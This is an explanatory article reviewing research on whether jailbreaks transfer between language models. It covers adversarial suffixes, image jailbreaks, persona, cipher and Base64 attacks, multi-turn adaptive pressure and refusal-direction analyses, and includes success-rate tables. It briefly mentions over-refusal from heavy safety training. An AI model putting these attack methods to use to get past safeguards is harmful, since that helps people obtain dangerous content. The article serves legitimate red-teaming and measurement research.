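# Do Jailbreaks Work on Every Large Language Model? Transfer, Multi-Turn Pressure and Differences in Robustness

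## What does it mean for a jailbreak to work on every model?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a large language model to produce content its safeguards should have stopped. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text in reply to what a user types (the prompt), and their developers try to keep them from helping with certain things, such as building weapons or writing malware. People who want that help look for jailbreaks, and so do researchers testing the safeguards.

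People often say that jailbreaks work on every model. This could mean that a single prompt works on all of them, or only that each model has some weakness of its own. Evidence that every model has a weakness doesn't show that one prompt works on them all. Distinguishing these claims requires defining a few terms, starting with what a jailbreak has to get past.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, using a collection so large that the model also picks up dangerous knowledge. It learns to refuse later, in what developers call post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that rated well. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, also describes adversarial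 training, in which developers attack their own model and then train it to refuse those attacks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares training on example answers, on examples that include the reasoning behind a safety decision, and on preferences between a better and a worse answer. Some developers also try to remove dangerous material from the text before training begins, but the collections are too large for anyone to be sure of catching all of it.

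Safety training makes a model likely to refuse prompts that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, but doesn't give it a list of forbidden topics to check requests against. Chat systems also usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same request can be refused on one try and answered on the next. Heavier safety training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words, a side effect that *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) calls over-refusal. Each developer therefore has to balance refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones, and there is no reason to expect them all to choose the same balance.

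### The model and the deployed system

A commercial chatbot consists of more than a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Refusal training is only one of these. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, adds input and output filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. The filters are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that only flag dangerous requests or answers. Providers can also log conversations, review them and ban users who seem malicious. Each of these layers misses some attacks, so developers combine them in the hope that one layer will stop what another misses, an approach called defence in depth.

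A deployed system is a model together with the safeguards its provider runs around it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A prompt that gets an answer from Mythos 5 may therefore fail on Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester has to check which model wrote the answer before deciding which model the jailbreak worked on.

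People also disagree about what an attack must achieve to count as a jailbreak. After the release of Fable 5, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of the model giving information on sensitive topics, including explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. At least part of this dispute is about whether it is enough for the model to say something it should not, or whether the attack must also defeat the safeguards around the model and produce useful help.

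Much research avoids the outer layers by using open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine what the model writes) anyone can download. A researcher can run such a model without the provider's filters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can also manipulate the generation process directly. A jailbreak that succeeds in this setting has overcome only the model's own training, so the same prompt may fail if the model is behind a good filter. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cautions that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor, so how much protection a filter adds has to be tested. When an attack on a hosted system fails, the tester often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack.

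Whether a jailbreak works can also depend on when it is tested. A provider can change the filters on a deployed system at any time, so a jailbreak that works now may fail later, while a downloaded model stays the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. A result on a deployed system should therefore include the test date as well as the system's name.

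### Kinds of attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hazard, which is the kind of harm someone asks for, from the attack, which is the way they ask. An attacker can use the same attack for many hazards, or try many attacks for a single hazard. A common attack is reframing, which presents the same harmful request as, for example, fiction, history or research.

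A static attack is fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic, a person or another model changes the attack in response to the target's replies. Adaptive attacks take more work because each one requires a new search against a live target.

A single-turn attack consists of one message, and a multi-turn attack spreads over several exchanges in one conversation. Either kind can be static or adaptive. A multi-turn attack is static if the attacker sends the same prepared follow-up whatever the model has said. An attacker can also run an adaptive attack using only single turns, by starting a new conversation for every try and rewriting the message each time. NIST describes an attack that is both multi-turn and adaptive, in which the attacker converses with the model through innocent-looking prompts and adjusts them along the way until the model produces what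 it would have refused at the start.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. A larger window leaves room for more turns of conversation, or for a lot of other text before the harmful request.

### Counting success

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate. This is either the share of harmful requests or the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, and the two can differ greatly.

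In a hypothetical test, a model receives ten harmful requests, each tried ten times, and gives a harmful answer in 12 of the 100 attempts. The attack success rate per attempt is 12%. The rate per request, which counts a request as broken if at least one of its ten tries succeeded, depends on how those 12 successes are distributed. It is 20% if they all fall on two requests, 60% if they fall on six, and 100% if every request gets at least one.

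Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the term itself misleading for this reason. It suggests a share of attacks, while published figures generally give the share of goals that an attacker met, and a study can raise its figure just by allowing more tries. If every try at a request has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

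1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is about 40%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries even though no single try becomes more effective.

Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks, where each try builds on the last, or when requests differ in difficulty. With the invented test's average of 12%, the formula predicts that ten tries will break 72% of requests. That is badly wrong for the model whose successes all fell on two requests, because more tries at the other eight add nothing if those never succeed.

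Per-attempt rates measure how a model treats someone who asks once, and at-least-one rates measure what an attacker who keeps trying can get. Both are valid, but they shouldn't be compared with each other. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success as well as on the number of tries. Maple and colleagues find three definitions in use: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt to respond, or its response fulfils the harmful purpose. A vague, useless answer meets the first definition but not the last. The person or model that applies the definition is called the judge, and judges make errors. The rate also depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do and which defences are switched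 on, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*. Without this information, an attack success rate is almost impossible to interpret.

It also helps to know what happens with no attack at all. A model that answers a third of harmful requests when someone simply asks will score at least that badly under most attacks, and the attack deserves little of the credit. Maple and colleagues therefore put the same requests to a system twice, once plainly and once in attacked form, and subtract:

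resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

A system that falls from 95% safe answers to 80% has a gap of 15 percentage points, while one that falls from 60% to 58% has a gap of only 2 but is still less safe. The gap is therefore best read alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

### Three claims inside one word

The word "universal" turns up often in writing about jailbreaks, and it runs together three claims:

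- **Breadth:** one jailbreak works on many requests.
- **Transfer:** one jailbreak works on many models.
- **No immunity:** every model has some jailbreak that works on it.

Developers and testers now mostly call a jailbreak "universal" when it works across many harmful requests on one system. Anthropic uses "universality" for the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works. FAR.AI describes a universal jailbreak as a reusable key, and to count as universal on its leaderboard, a jailbreak must work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that is universal in this sense may still fail on a different system.

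A jailbreak transfers when it is found on one model, the source, and also works on another, the target. Transfer can be partial. An attack may work on two other models and fail on ten, or it may work on all of them but succeed less often than it did on the source.

The claims that people most often confuse are transfer and no immunity. Suppose there are three models and three attacks in the world, with these results:

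| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack 1** | works | works | fails |
| **Attack 2** | fails | works | fails |
| **Attack 3** | fails | fails | works |

Every column contains a "works", so no model is immune, but no row is all "works", so no single attack succeeds on every model. Attack 1, for example, transfers from A to B but not to C. It would be true to report that every model can be jailbroken, but a reader who concluded that one attack works on all of them would be wrong. If one attack did work on every model, however, it would follow that no model is immune.

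The claims also need different evidence. A single resistant model is enough to refute the claim that a given attack works everywhere. One successful attack shows that a model is not immune, even if it achieves very little, but failed attacks can't prove immunity because the next one might succeed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* asserts that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, which draw out some information in specific circumstances. This means that no model is immune, but not that any of these jailbreaks works broadly. The claim that every model has a universal jailbreak would be much stronger and more worrying.

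The word "jailbreak" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a particular prompt or a method for producing prompts. An adaptive method that starts afresh on each model might break all of them with a different prompt each time. The method would then work on every model, even though each prompt might work on only one. Running an adaptive search separately on each model tests whether any model is immune to it. To test transfer, researchers have to try a finished attack on other models without changing it.

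Whether jailbreaks work on every model therefore involves several questions. One is how often a jailbreak found on one model succeeds on another, and what determines whether it does. Another is whether any deployed system has withstood attackers who adapt and persist, over a long conversation if necessary. Even if no model is immune, models can still differ considerably in how they respond to reworded requests, multiple turns or very long contexts, and in how much effort it takes to break them.

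## How often does a jailbreak found on one model work on another?

The belief that one automatically generated text can jailbreak many models comes largely from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote a program that searches for a suffix, a short and mostly meaningless string to add to the end of a harmful request. The program needs access to the parameters of the model it attacks, so it only runs on open-weight models. They ran it on two sizes of the chat model Vicuna, and then on Vicuna together with a second model family, Guanaco. In each run, they looked for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests.

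They then added the suffixes, unchanged, to 388 other requests and sent these to five commercial models whose parameters they had never seen. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered.

| Target | Plain request | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
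| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

These rates are high for suffixes that nobody had tuned on the target models, but they don't show that any one suffix works on every model. Claude 2 answered only about eight of the 388 requests even when the attacker could use every suffix. The last column counts a request as a success if at least one suffix worked, whether one of the three short ones or a longer one made by joining them. The long suffix alone reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, where it did worse than the short ones. The PaLM 2 tests allowed eight tries at each prompt and the GPT and Claude tests allowed one, so the PaLM 2 row isn't quite comparable with the others.

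Sources quote this result differently, partly because the paper itself gives several figures. Its introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the results table gives 86.6% and 46.9%.

### The retest

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They reported only how much the suffix raised the success rate over the plain request, counting any fall as zero. They replaced the earlier string-matching check, which they considered brittle, with a model trained to recognise harmful content. They also used more varied requests, because the original set was repetitive (25 of its requests contained the word "bomb").

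Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling 7B beta, the average gain was zero, even though the test used the same requests as the search for suffixes, which should have made success easier. Suffixes tuned on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model didn't work on the other. Among commercial models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They note that providers may since have patched such models against these suffixes.

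Part of this failure came before any transfer, because some suffixes barely worked on the models they were tuned on. Suffixes tuned directly on Llama 2 13B raised its attack success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three suffixes tuned on both Llama 2 models together drew no harmful responses from either. Meade and colleagues therefore conclude that this search doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist. That is still enough to rule out treating the 2023 result as a general property of suffixes.

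### Recent rates

Most jailbreaks are readable text, and newer studies cover a wider range of them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attacks in *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments. They used each attack to write prompts against four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B), then tried those prompts on three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B).

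The best attack succeeded on the targets 43.4% of the time on average. It searches for a prompt using the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words. Persuasion came second at 35.8%, and disguising the request as an ordinary task came third at 32.3%. The median attack of the 13 succeeded 22.9% of the time, and one that writes requests in cipher succeeded 3.7% of the time. The success rate can therefore vary roughly twelvefold with the choice of attack, even on the same models. All three targets were open-weight models, so the 43.4% figure is weak evidence of how often jailbreaks transfer to a commercial system with filters around it.

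In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 169 jailbreak prompts covering different combinations of harm, setting and technique. They tuned the prompts on one model, Qwen2.5 14B, then sent the tuned versions to 45 other models, nine of them closed commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A separate model judged the answers. The table shows selected results, with the success rate of the same prompts before tuning where the paper gives one.

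| Target | Transfer rate (%) | Before tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.8 | 39.6 |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 67.7 | 10.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of all 45 targets and OpenChat 3.6 the highest. Newer models in a family didn't always have a lower rate than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered more of the prompts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 answered slightly more than GPT-4.1, a difference of about six prompts out of 169. All the closed models tested are older than Claude Fable 5.

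The right-hand column matters because the prompts were jailbreak attempts even before they were tuned on Qwen. Without tuning, 21.4% of them worked on Llama 3.1 8B, so tuning accounts for only about half of the 41.2% that worked afterwards. The closed models have no such figure, and many of the same prompts might have worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 untuned. Its 20.8% success rate still shows that prompts made without access to Claude can work on it, but it doesn't show how much tuning on Qwen contributed.

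Each transfer rate is also an average over two searches. One looked for prompts that broke Qwen as strongly as possible, and the other favoured prompts for which a small change would shift Qwen's behaviour a lot. The first search had a higher success rate on Qwen (71.6% against 48.4%), but the second did better on all 45 targets, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rates were 16.1% and 25.5%. Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023, when transfer to commercial models rose during the first half of a search and then fell as the program kept refining the suffix on its source models. The prompt that works best on the source model may therefore not be the one that transfers best.

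### Image jailbreaks

The clearest failure of jailbreaks to transfer was found in models that accept images as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) adjusted an image's pixels until a model given the image with a harmful request would comply. They attacked and tested more than 40 open-weight models, built from various combinations of image-processing parts and language models.

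The method always worked on the model used to tune the image, and the jailbreaks were universal in the sense that one image worked for many different requests. They had almost no effect on other models, even when the two models shared a language model or image-processing component, and whether or not the first had been through safety training. A single image tuned on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none of the models outside the group. Tuning on more models had helped the text suffixes of 2023 transfer to some targets, but it didn't help these images transfer.

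Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which jailbreaks would transfer. They tested models that started from identical parameters and differed only in having some extra training data. On a scale of how harmful and useful the answers were, the image raised these models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Nothing transferred when the models differed in the order in which developers had trained their parts. Extra training on the same data also weakened transfer. After three passes through the data instead of one, the model scored about 40% with the image, not far above the 30% or so it scored without it.

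Images transferred strongly only when they were tuned on eight near-copies of the target model. They then worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack, except when the target's training order was different. An outside attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that such attacks are impossible. Their result covers images computed from a model's parameters, not pictures that contain written instructions. But the search was large and the experimenters wanted it to succeed, so their failure is better evidence than the usual failed attack.

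### Why transfer often runs one way

How often jailbreaks transfer from model A to model B is a poor predictor of how often they transfer from B to A. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open-weight models and compared transfer in both directions for one pair. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, the more resistant of the two, worked on Qwen2.5 3B more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. The comparison excluded requests that the target would have answered without a suffix.

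A plausible reason is that the search for a jailbreak stops once it finds one that works on the source model. If that model has little resistance, a weak attack is enough, and the same attack may fail on a more resistant model. A search against the more resistant model has to find a stronger attack, which will often work on the less resistant one too. A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant.

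Xu and colleagues take the argument a step further. A prompt written against a resistant model may fail there and still break a weaker one. They measure this with

transfer ratio = success rate on the target ÷ success rate on the source

which is above 1 when prompts do better on the target than on the model they were written for. Three of their 13 attacks had an average ratio above 1, and for one of them, which breaks a request into pieces, it was 2.62.

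That figure is so large because it comes from dividing by a very small number: the attack succeeded on just 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its success rate averaged about 26% across the four sources and about 11% across the targets. The other two attacks with ratios above 1 were also less successful on the targets than on the sources overall, so the high ratios don't mean that attacks generally get better when moved to another model. They probably come from prompts written against the most resistant sources, which fits the one-way explanation.

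There are exceptions in both directions. Vicuna was easy to break, yet suffixes found on it worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A resistant model can also be a poor source because the search finds nothing there, as happened with Llama 2. Resistance also doesn't seem to lie on a single scale. Prompts that Wu and colleagues tuned directly on OpenChat 3.6 succeeded against it 24.6% of the time, which would suggest a fairly robust model, but prompts tuned on Qwen succeeded 67.7% of the time. Llama 3.2 11B showed the reverse, with a success rate of 57.8% for direct tuning and 24.0% for transfer.

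Some of the asymmetry may also come from the target model rather than the source. In the experiment by Ball and colleagues, Qwen was the most susceptible of the four models even to suffixes generated on Qwen for some other request. If most suffixes work on a model, suffixes from any source will appear to transfer to it. A fair test of a source would compare it with other sources on the same target, which can't be done with only the two directions between one pair of models.

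### What moves the headline rate

How well a jailbreak transfers can depend on which models it was developed on. In the 2023 experiment, the better of the two suffixes tuned on Vicuna alone broke Claude 1 on 2.6% of requests, while the suffix tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco together broke it on 37.6%. The same change lowered the rate on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. A researcher who tested only the Vicuna suffixes, and only on Claude 1, would have concluded that suffixes hardly transfer.

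The choice of targets matters just as much. The simple average over all 45 targets in *JailBound* is 43.5%, but it is 46.5% for the 36 open-weight targets, 31.6% for the nine closed ones, 61.8% for the three Vicuna models and 20.8% for the three Claude models. Any of these could be reported as the transfer rate of the same 169 prompts. The overall average is close to the 43.4% that Xu and colleagues found for their best attack, but this is a coincidence, because their figure averages over different sources, targets and requests.

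Transfer also depends on the request. Ball and colleagues found that some requests could be jailbroken with many suffixes and others with almost none, and that a suffix could fail on the request it was made for but work on others. Their statistical analysis of nearly a million combinations for each of the four models accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in success, and most of that was due to which request and which suffix were used. A test set with more of the easy requests would therefore give a higher transfer rate, even with the same attack and models.

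The transfer rate also depends on which prompts are counted. Suppose an attack produces 100 prompts against a source model, and 50 of them work there. On a target model 30 work, including 25 of those 50. The transfer rate is 30% if every prompt counts, and 50% if only the prompts that worked on the source count. Xu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both count every prompt. Their rates therefore measure how often text written against one model works on another, which is slightly different from how often a successful jailbreak transfers.

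At a rate of about 40%, most attempts fail, so the rate doesn't support the claim that jailbreaks work on all models. The 41.2% for Llama 3.1 8B means that roughly 70 of 169 different prompts worked on that one model. The prompts that worked on Gemini may have been different ones, so the rate doesn't show that one prompt works on 40% of models. An average over several pairs of models leaves out even more detail. Twelve pairs, the number Xu and colleagues tested, could average 42% because every pair is near 42%, or because five pairs transfer perfectly and seven not at all.

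The lowest success rate in a study limits how many prompts could have worked on every model. In *JailBound*, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rates, answering 13.7% of the prompts from one of the two searches and 21.3% from the other. At most about 23 prompts from the first search and 36 from the second could have worked on all 45 targets, and the true number could be zero.

A 40% rate is equally hard to reconcile with "no transfer", at least when the target refuses nearly all the same requests if asked plainly. That rate is also for a single prompt, and an attacker can transfer several. How much the extra prompts help depends on the target. On GPT-3.5, the suffix tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 47.4% of requests, and the set of four worked on 86.6%. On Claude 2, the same set raised the rate only from 1.8% to 2.1%.

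## Why do some jailbreaks transfer and others fail?

One explanation for why jailbreaks transfer is that developers train their models to refuse in similar ways. This training leaves similar gaps, so a prompt that works on one model often works on another. A newer explanation is that models with similar internal representations of text share weaknesses, whatever their safety training was like. If the newer explanation is right, better safety training may not be enough to stop jailbreaks from transferring.

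### Gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the best-known version of the first explanation. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, one of which they called competing objectives. A chat model's training rewards plausible text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and these can conflict. An attacker can exploit the conflict with a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction. One such prompt required the answer to begin with words that a refusal would rarely follow. When the researchers replaced those words with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

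The other failure is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a huge, varied collection of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. It may therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions written in Base64, a standard computer encoding that makes English unreadable to most people, but their safety training probably contained nothing like it.

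Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests that Wei and colleagues tested, including all 32 taken from the developers' own safety testing. An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of disguise. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

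This explanation of why jailbreaks exist also has consequences for transfer. Nearly every chat model has been trained to follow instructions, so attacks that exploit competing objectives should work on many of them. An attack that relies on an unusual format should transfer less reliably, because the target must understand the format and also lack safety training on it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds the hypothesis that combining techniques can take a prompt outside what safety training covers, even if the model resists each technique alone.

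### Models that represent prompts alike

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for the cause in the models' internal representations. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Prompts that the model treats as related tend to have similar activations. Activations can't be compared directly between models, since one model's list may be twice as long as another's, but researchers can compare which prompts have similar activations in each model.

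The study covered 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. They then compared the lists from two models:

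similarity = neighbours that appear in both lists ÷ neighbours that appear in at least one

If the two lists for each prompt share 50 neighbours, the similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. Lists drawn at random would share only about one neighbour. Scores above 0.5 were rare. Because all the prompts were harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). A prompt's strength is its average score over the source model's ten answers. It succeeds on the target model if at least one of that model's ten answers scores 0.5 or more. One fully harmful answer and nine refusals would therefore give a prompt a strength of only 0.1 on the source model, but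 would count as a success on the target.

Across ten repeats of each prompt, the scores for nearly one prompt in five spanned the full range from 0 to 1. If a study collects only one answer per prompt, a jailbreak can easily appear not to transfer just by chance.

Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts transfer. They calculated the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. No pair of very similar models had a low value. Values for less similar pairs varied widely, and some were high, so similarity isn't necessary for strength to predict transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the value rose more steadily with similarity. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that across all the models,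 similarity only "loosely correlates" with transfer.

This measure shows whether the source model ranks the prompts correctly, not how many of them work on the target. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts broke the target, and those were the ten strongest on the source, the value would be a perfect 1 even though almost none of the prompts had transferred. The measure also averages the two directions between a pair of models, which hides any one-way transfer. Similarity can't explain one-way transfer because it is the same in both directions.

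The steadier relationship among large models is also based on little data. Only six of the 20 models had at least 14 billion parameters, giving 15 pairs. Three of those six were Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Models in the same family tend to be similar, and Angell notes that they may share training data. Some of the apparent effect of similarity could therefore come from shared data, possibly including safety data.

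### Does similarity cause transfer?

Angell and colleagues then raised similarity deliberately to see whether transfer rose with it. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other, using only its answers to harmless prompts. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that the average number of shared neighbours went from about 44 to about 59 out of 100. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Transfer from the student to the model it imitated also rose in all three pairs, and it rose most in the pair with the largest models.

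In one version of the test, the researchers used the same 10,329 prompts before and after training the student and left the target model unchanged, so every prompt worked on the target exactly as well as before. The transfer score still rose because it averages only over prompts that are strong on the student, and training had changed which prompts those were. The student had become a better guide to the target's weaknesses.

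An example from Angell's talk shows how this can happen. A well-known persona jailbreak, which tells the model to play an amoral character, had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had learned to imitate Llama's harmless answers, it resisted the jailbreak much better. Once a prompt like this is no longer strong on the student, it drops out of the average, which removes one of the failures to transfer.

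The other version of the test is better evidence of a cause. Angell and colleagues generated one set of suffixes against each student before its training and a new set afterward. The new set worked better on the target. The test covered only one type of attack, three pairs of models and one training method.

Training also changes more than how similar the models are. The researchers mixed some of the student's own refusals into the training data to preserve its safeguards, and Angell said that without them the student's safety training broke down completely. When someone in the audience asked whether Qwen's new resistance came from Llama or was just a side effect of further training, Angell replied that there might not be enough evidence to tell. Training the same student to imitate several models, some resistant to the persona and some not, would help separate these possibilities.

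### Personas and ciphers

In the version of the study published at the ICLR conference in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise a request by manipulating its letters. In his talk, Angell uses "persona" broadly to include rewritten requests that appeal to authority or claim an educational purpose.

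The researchers would expect this if shared representations cause transfer. Persona attacks are written in ordinary language, which different models represent in similar ways. They think a cipher instead relies on a quirk in how one model handles strange text, which other models may not share.

Some of the targets may also have been unable to read the ciphers. Angell gives an example in which removing the vowels from a request confused the model, which then gave a harmless answer about something else. That kind of failure is not much evidence of whether two models share a weakness. It may have been common in this study, since six of the 20 models had 2 billion parameters or fewer.

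The account based on safety training also predicts that personas transfer better than ciphers. Wei and colleagues classed a famous role-play jailbreak as a case of competing objectives, which most chat models have, and ciphers as a case of mismatched generalization, which depends on what the model can read. Personas do seem to transfer better, but since both explanations predict this, it doesn't favour either. A more informative test would include only models that can answer harmless questions in the cipher. If none of these models had safety training that covered the cipher, Wei's account would predict that the attack works on most of them, while the idea of model-specific quirks would predict that it still often fails.

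Persona attacks have limits too. By Angell's estimate, the amoral-character prompt worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models.

### The refusal direction

Neither explanation says what happens inside a model when a jailbreak works. Ball and colleagues studied this with the suffixes that they had generated on four small models. They used what researchers call the refusal direction, which is a difference between two averages:

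refusal direction = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts

Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. Ball and colleagues used it to define three quantities:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the activations for a request, with no suffix, point along the refusal direction.
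- **Suffix push** is how much the suffix reduces that amount.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. The refusal direction points to the right and has a length of 1. A harmful request is 5 units to the right and 2 units up, and adding a suffix moves it to 1 unit right and 5 units up. The refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

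Ball and colleagues then estimated how each quantity relates to success when all three are considered together. The table converts their results into factors. Each factor is the number by which the odds of success are multiplied when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A factor below 1 means success becomes less likely. A factor of 21 raises a 1% chance of success to about 18%.

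| Suffixes tested on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.28 | 21 | 1.3 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.01 | 32 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 | 37 | 0.8 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.84 (not significant) | 2.9 | 1.7 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, using suffixes from Llama 3.2 | 0.28 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 35% |

Suffix push has the most consistent effect, raising the odds of success in every row. Orthogonal shift is associated with more success on some models and less on others. In a separate analysis, Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

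The first four rows cover transfer between requests on the same model, and only the last row covers transfer between models. In the opposite direction, from Qwen to Llama 3.2, none of the three quantities had a significant effect, probably because so few of those suffixes worked.

It is also not very surprising that a suffix which stops a model from refusing weakens an internal signal associated with refusal. This finding describes how a suffix works inside one model, but an explanation of transfer must also show why the same suffix would affect two separately trained models in the same way. Shared representations could be the reason, but Ball and colleagues didn't measure how similar their models were.

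Their interventions had modest effects. When they reworded requests, versions with lower refusal connectivity were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which corresponds to less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. They also changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2. Favouring a larger push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 combinations. Each of these gains comes from the best of six settings, so luck may have contributed, and the strongest settings made the suffixes less successful than those from the original search. They tested the modified suffixes across requests on a single model, so transfer to other models remains unknown.

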